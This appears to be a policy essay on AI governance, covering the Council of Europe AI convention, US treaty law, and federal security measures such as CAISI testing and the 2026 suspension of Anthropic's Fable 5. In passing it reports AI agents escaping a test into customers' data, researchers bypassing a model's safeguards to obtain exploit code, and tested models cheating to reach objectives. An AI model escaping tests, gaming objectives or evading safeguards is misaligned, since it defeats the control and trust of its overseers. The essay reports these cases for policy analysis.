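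The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI aims to keep the technology consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and runs the European Court of Human Rights. The United States is only an observer there, but according to the Council, it helped draft the treaty, as did Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries.

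### What a party must do

The convention puts its duties on governments. The table lists the main ones in the treaty text from the Council of Europe (2024).

| Subject | Duty of each party | What the party decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (Articles 7–13) | Follow seven principles, including privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and reliability | How to fit them into its own legal system |
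| Remedies (Article 14) | Give people whose rights an AI system violates a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision | Which systems affect rights significantly enough to count |
| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine | When notice is appropriate |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Which systems need testing before use, and whether to ban any use |
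| Reporting (Article 24) | Report to the other parties within two years, then periodically | Nothing alone, since the parties choose the format together |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Have an independent body with the power and expertise to check compliance | Whether an existing body can do the job |

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system turns down a woman who qualifies. Her government must have measures in place so that the city documents how it uses the system, she can learn enough to challenge the refusal, and some authority will hear her complaint.

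Many governments already have laws that do much of what the convention requires. Most of its duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) notes that the drafters chose this wording so that parties could rely on existing measures. Administrative guidance and other non-binding measures can count. The drafters also did not intend to create any new human rights obligations. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government accused of doing too little would cite it.

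The convention has very little in common with the reporting rules in Biden's order. It has no computing threshold, no duty on developers to report incidents, and no rules on model weights or weapons. Its closest parallel to the frontier laws is a nonbinding passage on human oversight in the explanatory report, which suggests that AI systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override. The passage concerns systems that make or shape decisions about people's rights.

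### Private companies, security and research

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must address the risks but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

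In June 2026, the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, listed three declarations on how parties will address private companies. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The United States had made no declaration and need not make one until it ratifies.

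This choice was the most disputed part of the treaty. Press reports in early 2024 described the United States as the main advocate of letting countries leave the private sector out. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's treatment of public bodies and companies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

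A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. If a hospital and an intelligence agency use the same model, the convention still covers the hospital's use.

The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The Hugging Face attack might meet that exception, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into customers' data. Even then, the duty to respond would fall on the government, not OpenAI.

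### From signature to obligation

A signature shows that a government intends to join a treaty. A state takes on the main obligations of a treaty like this one only once it has ratified, by depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and the treaty has entered into force.

The US Constitution lets the president ratify a treaty once two-thirds of the senators present consent, or 67 if all 100 take part. The United States joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention this way, signing it in 2001 and ratifying it in 2006. Biden left office without sending the AI convention to the Senate.

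Presidents also join many international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers, or the president can accept it alone if existing law lets the government carry it out. The convention's "adopt or maintain" wording would help a president who wanted to accept it alone, because the administration could argue that civil rights, privacy and consumer protection laws already met the obligations. Senators might well object that a human rights treaty should be submitted to them.

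The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In June 2026 Verdragenbank listed 20 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

The EU's decision to join makes the remaining ratifications harder to obtain. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which records EU governments' approval, concludes that only the EU should become a party, not its 27 member countries. That leaves the other 19 members of the Council of Europe to supply the three ratifications. Fourteen of them, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, had signed by June.

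The EU's member countries could still join the treaty later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, where the parties will discuss how to apply the treaty. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member countries join too. But the parties adopt the voting rules only after the treaty is in force, so this fallback does not help bring it into force.

Once the last necessary country ratifies, three months must pass, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If that country ratified on 15 January 2027, the three months would end on 15 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

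### What the signature alone requires

Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and never ratified it either, but it accepts that many of the convention's provisions reflect customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Most lawyers include Article 18 among these provisions, though they disagree about its scope.

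Defeating a treaty's purpose takes much more than falling short of its standards. The textbook example is a state that signs a treaty promising to return a work of art, then destroys the work before the treaty takes effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order was not comparable, because a later government could still adopt every measure in the convention. A binding promise to another country never to regulate AI would come closer to defeating the convention's purpose.

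A government can end even this duty by letter. President Bill Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The Trump administration sent a similar letter in 2019 about the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed.

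Trump had not renounced the US signature of the AI convention by June 2026, when Verdragenbank still listed the signature and no renunciation. This is probably not a sign of support. The review he ordered in February 2025 covered treaties to which the United States was a party, which excluded those it had only signed. In January 2026 he ordered the country out of 66 international bodies and agreements, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts. The AI signature does his administration no harm, so it has little reason to withdraw it.

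### What a US developer would have noticed

If Biden had ratified the convention and nothing else had changed, it would have had two ratifications in June 2026 and would still not have been in force, so American developers would have noticed no difference.

A fairer test assumes that enough other countries had also ratified for the convention to be in force by January 2025, and that the United States had declared it would deal with private companies through existing law and voluntary measures. Trump's revocation of Biden's order would still have ended OpenAI's duty to report its training runs, because the convention never required such reports. Another party could complain that the United States was doing less than before, and the United States could answer that it was maintaining its other laws. The convention provides for negotiation to settle such disputes, with no court and no penalties.

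If the United States had made Norway's choice, it would have promised to apply the convention's rules on risk management, documentation and complaints to private companies. But the convention would not have regulated American companies by itself. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only if Congress implements it or the treaty is meant to apply directly. The convention requires governments to adopt measures, so Congress would have had to pass a law to bind companies. Without one, the United States could have violated the convention even though its developers had broken no rule.

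Ratification would have affected companies that supply AI to government agencies more, because every party must apply the convention to them, but even for them the change would have been modest. The White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, but the new rules still required testing and impact assessments for high-impact systems. The convention might not have bound state and city agencies, since it lets a federal country limit its obligations to what its constitution allows the central government to do.

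Ratification could also have weakened the state frontier laws. California lost the Holocaust insurance case because of formal agreements with foreign governments. If the United States had formally told the other parties that it would rely on voluntary measures for private companies, a developer could have argued that SB 53 interfered with that policy. California would have had a good answer, because Article 22 leaves every party free to give more protection than the convention requires. But the developer would have had a formal international commitment to cite, which it lacks today.

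American companies can work with the Council of Europe even if the US does not ratify its AI convention. In October 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement to cooperate with the Council on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the convention, which only states and the EU can join.

### The Paris climate agreement, joined twice and left twice

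Joining a treaty would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in it, as the Paris climate agreement shows. President Barack Obama accepted the agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a party could not give notice in its first three years and the notice took a year to take effect, so the country did not leave until 4 November 2020. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, with effect from February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

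The AI convention is easier to leave than the Paris Agreement. A party can give notice at any time, and its membership ends on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the United States had been a party and had given notice on 27 January 2025, the day it did so for Paris, it would have been out by 1 May, almost nine months before it left Paris. Withdrawal is slower than revoking an executive order, but it can be completed well within a single presidential term.

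Senate consent would not necessarily have made the commitment safer. The Senate approved the 1992 UN climate convention, and Trump ordered the US to withdraw from it in January 2026 without another Senate vote. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed in 1979. A federal statute would better protect AI safety rules from a later president, because only Congress can repeal it.

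### The case for holding a place open

Supporters of the convention can draw a more hopeful lesson from the Paris Agreement. Biden could rejoin it within a month because it had continued without the United States. A later president who wanted an international commitment on AI would likewise have a finished text, which took about five years to draft. If the convention were in force, the United States would be bound three to four months after ratifying it.

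The convention may also become more useful, because its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, much as governments built the Paris agreement on the 1992 climate convention. A future protocol could cover loss of control or incident reporting if the parties tied it to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Amendments take effect only when every party accepts them, so a hostile US administration could block them if the United States were a party. While it stays outside, the other parties can strengthen the text without its consent.

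Most of these advantages come from the convention's existence rather than the American signature. Article 30 leaves the convention open to every state that helped draft it and sets no deadline for signing, so a future president could sign again even if Trump withdrew the signature. The signature does put the United States in a slightly better position in the meantime. The Council of Europe strongly encourages parties to invite countries that have signed but not ratified to share information on how they deal with AI risks, although those countries have no duty to reply.

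The EU's record since ratifying suggests that even committed parties will keep their freedom to change course. It declared that it would carry out the convention through the AI Act, but ten weeks later its postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems took effect. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and lending, which are much closer to the convention's subject than frontier models are. The delay broke no obligation under the convention, which was not yet in force.

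## Safety work that only a national government can do

Neither California nor the European Commission can read American intelligence reports, consult the designers of American nuclear weapons or decide which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing among the resources no private company can replicate. OpenAI has a reason to stress this because it wants a single federal framework, but it is right about these resources. The table lists six kinds of safety work that depend on national powers, with the best available substitute for each.

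| Function | What it requires | Best partial substitute | Where the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing against classified threats | Secret knowledge of weapons and hacking, cleared staff, secure computers | Britain's AI Security Institute | Needs the developer's consent, and Washington can cut it off |
| Intelligence on theft and foreign laboratories | Power to spy abroad and investigate at home | Developers' own security teams | They see little beyond their own systems |
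| Control of chip and model exports | Federal export law | The Netherlands and Japan, for chip-making machines | No authority over American models |
| Stopping a release in an emergency | Legal power to act within hours | European Commission | Its orders apply only to the EU market |
| Rules for military and intelligence use | Command of the armed forces, access to secret programmes | Developers' contract terms | The government can punish or replace the developer |
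| Agreements with rival powers | Power to make treaties, means to verify them | Other governments and the United Nations | They cannot commit the United States |

The Trump administration took up several of these functions in 2026. Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Mythos.

### Testing with classified knowledge

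Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US government treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. An auditor in Illinois would need to know the right answer to judge whether a model gives real help with a warhead, and nobody could lawfully share that answer with an auditor without a security clearance.

Private testers can do more in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and a developer can hire virologists. They know much less about what particular terrorist groups or foreign programmes are trying to do and where they are stuck. Hacking is the easiest ability to test privately, because a tester can have the model attack real software and see whether it breaks in, but intelligence agencies know of unpublished software flaws.

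CAISI gives developers a way to use this federal knowledge. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It first signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. CAISI's testers can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

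Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to find out what a thief or a skilled attacker could get out of a model, which they cannot learn from a public version that refuses dangerous requests. No state official has a right to this access. However, CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release because of what it finds.

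Trump's order of 2 June 2026 shifted this work towards the intelligence agencies. He told them to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

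A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after technology leaders reportedly objected, and Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

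The threshold depends entirely on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, or one whose main danger was evading human control. Biden's order named all three dangers. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the June order gives developers no particular reason to request those tests.

PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the government's improvised approach on its failure to prepare or to hire the necessary experts. This criticism is unfair to CAISI, which had already completed 40 evaluations, but it is more reasonable for an administration that built its review process in two months.

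### Theft and foreign laboratories

A developer can see that thousands of accounts are sending its model suspicious questions, but it usually cannot see who is behind them or where the answers go. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, adds that, according to Kratsios, Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

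Anthropic might have detected the queries itself, since distillation on that scale shows up in a company's logs. But tracing servers in Thailand requires intelligence agencies or the cooperation of a foreign government. Outsiders had to take much of the accusation on trust, as is common when intelligence is made public for a political purpose.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and it reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries. Telling legitimate distillation from adversarial distillation can depend on who owns or directs a company, which is again a question for intelligence agencies.

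The state frontier laws help very little against the theft or copying of models. California doesn't require a report of stolen weights until someone is hurt, and that requirement doesn't cover copying a model through its answers, which involves no access to the weights. The EU's security duty is stronger, but the AI Office, like the states, has no intelligence service. European governments do, and several share intelligence with Washington, but they have less reach into Chinese companies than the US government does and less reason to protect American ones.

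### Exports of chips and models

Export controls on advanced chips and model weights depend on federal law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Biden administration's last major AI rule, the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it kept advanced chips out of arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. It also limited exports of model weights for the first time. In most of the world, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store the weights of the largest closed models, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

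The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and no state or foreign government could have kept it in force. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had already given the president control over sanctions on that country. A California rule on chip sales to China would conflict with federal export law in the same way.

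Allies can do some of this work. The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking machines and could continue if the United States stopped. But they adopted their strictest controls after American pressure, and Dutch officials have no authority over an American company's chips or models.

Export controls also work badly on models whose weights anyone can download, and the diffusion rule exempted such models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help at certain chokepoints after a developer loses control of the weights. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, while Beijing was considering its own export limits.

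### Eighteen days in June

A company can hold back a dangerous model without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and had no plans for a broad release, according to Sora. But the company can change such a limit. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5.

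Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

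The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this a narrow problem that did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

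Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of over 99 percent, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. The suspension had led to better safeguards, but the flaw that prompted it was probably minor.

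#### Whether the letter was lawful

Commerce has long sent companies private letters telling them a particular export needs a licence, often for chip equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is not new but the breadth of the order is unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

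Both grounds have problems. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Most people use Fable 5 this way. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that authority now. The military intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's online Executive Power series concludes that the directive did not fit the definition of an export.

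Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Lutnick withdrew it, so the limits of the power are still uncertain.

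#### What other venues could have done

No state law in force would have let an official order this suspension. California's attorney general can ask a judge for an emergency order under older laws, but he would need evidence of a violation. The European Commission can now order interim measures, so it would probably be a better substitute next time, though only for the EU market.

The American power also has a large gap, because export controls concern foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. Lutnick's letter also would not have stopped American employees from running the model inside the company. Stopping an AI system that was escaping its developer's control would require a different kind of order, which is one reason Senate negotiators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed a power to block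 or suspend models directly.

The controls were also easy to reverse. Lutnick imposed them with one letter and ended them with another, and neither Congress nor a court had to approve. A successor who thought the risk exaggerated could decline to impose controls without having to repeal anything.

### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Trump's June order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A second Just Security article argues that he could not have created such a system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

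On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the next day but said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

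Critics from different political camps called this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, described an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) make a similar case from the left.

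They are largely right. The request to OpenAI carried no formal penalty, but it came 13 days after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to shut down its best models. A company that refused could reasonably expect a similar letter. Developers whose models fall below the NSA's threshold face much less of this pressure, so the description fits only a handful of companies.

An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June system arbitrary and the worst version of licensing. Anthropic objected on similar grounds. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

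Transformer also suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration over military use of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that theory but does not rule it out, because the government only asked OpenAI to limit a launch, whereas it cut off Anthropic's existing customers. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted for safety reasons or in retaliation.

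RANE, a risk intelligence firm, raises the opposite concern, that the restrictions will slow American companies and help Chinese competitors win foreign customers. An 18-day interruption is too short to test this, but foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

### The seven-page secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and reviewed it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller laboratories objected, and critics feared that Washington was deciding who would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can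 see and question it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists Josh Becker, the California state senator behind the "speed limits" bill, among those who filed declarations in support. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged publication.

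The government agreed to a narrower request in September but withheld everything on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government relied on exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

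Some secrecy makes sense, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what the agency considers dangerous. Those risks do not explain why the public cannot know which companies take part or what legal authority the government relies on, information that Protect Democracy had requested.

Secrecy also weakens the link between federal and state law, because California's officials cannot decide whether a federal reporting standard matches their own if they have not read it. A later administration could abandon the framework without outsiders knowing what it had dropped.

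### Military and intelligence use

The exemptions in SB 53 and the EU AI Act leave lawful military use to the federal government. If the Pentagon used a frontier model to plan a cyberattack that was lawful under American law but accidentally disabled hospitals abroad, neither law would cover the government's decision. But if the same model escaped during the developer's own tests and injured someone, SB 53 would require the developer to report it.

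Removing California's exemption would not help much. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a state could not even require a post office driver to hold a state driving licence while delivering the mail. The same reasoning would prevent a state from regulating an Air Force targeting system.

The president commands the armed forces and Congress controls their funding. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are department policy, so the administration can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Limits set by statute would be safer from reversal. Members of the congressional intelligence and armed services committees are among the few people outside the executive branch who can see classified programmes.

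A developer can set limits through its contracts, and Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for military use of its Claude models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026. Other developers could see that setting such conditions might be risky. Contract terms are weakest against a government that strongly objects to them, but they still have some value because replacing a leading model takes time and the dispute becomes public.

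### Agreements with rival powers

The Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for any binding agreement with a foreign power. California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese provinces, and it could sign similar ones on AI safety research. It could not promise Beijing that American laboratories would limit a training run or that the United States would keep AI out of nuclear command.

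Presidents can make international promises about AI informally. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided for no inspections, and it would bind a later president no more than Biden's executive order on AI did. A verified agreement would need intelligence on data centres and chips, and officials with the authority to make American companies comply.

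Other governments can bring the United States and China together. Britain persuaded both to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shared risks call for monitoring, emergency channels between governments and technical ways to shut models down, but that none of this can start without the United States and its companies.

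### The British institute that tests American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a foreign government can test American models in depth. AISI is part of a government that has its own nuclear weapons and an intelligence service, GCHQ, that works closely with the NSA, so Britain can supply some of the classified knowledge that US state regulators lack.

AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In July, AISI published research showing that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach an objective. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) credits AISI with world-leading technical credibility.

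Developers grant this access voluntarily. No British statute requires it, since the government never introduced its promised AI bill. Companies give AISI access because its testers find flaws that are useful to know about and its approval carries weight with customers and other governments. This voluntary arrangement has worked well so far. The EU spent months asking for access to Mythos while British testers were working on American models before launch.

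AISI cannot order a fix or delay a release, however, and Washington can end its access to any closed American model. The 12 June letter did so incidentally. British officials are foreign persons, so until the controls ended, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Chatham House points out that such restrictions shut out foreign safety institutes and weaken the evidence that allies would need in a shared crisis.

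The voluntary framework might restrict AISI in a less visible way. Conner asks whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which is unclear because the framework is secret. Even if it does not, the June order gives US officials up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get access, and a say in who those partners are. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access to frontier models as moving out of open politics.

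Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain run advanced models on its own soil as protection against a "foreign kill switch". This would help with models whose weights are public, which AISI can already test without anyone's permission. The developer of a closed American model would have to send its weights abroad, and Washington could require a licence for that too.

AISI is therefore a good hedge if the US government loses interest in testing, but a poor one if the government objects to it. On testing, the January 2025 reversal was mostly a loss of interest. Trump revoked Biden's order but left British access to American models in place, and AISI was still testing them more than 16 months later. If CAISI closed tomorrow and Washington did nothing else, developers could still have AISI test their models.

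Britain could try to make its access harder to withdraw. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and its trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A standing exemption for AISI's testers, written into any future control on a model, would let them keep working during the next emergency, although the Commerce Department could revoke it too.
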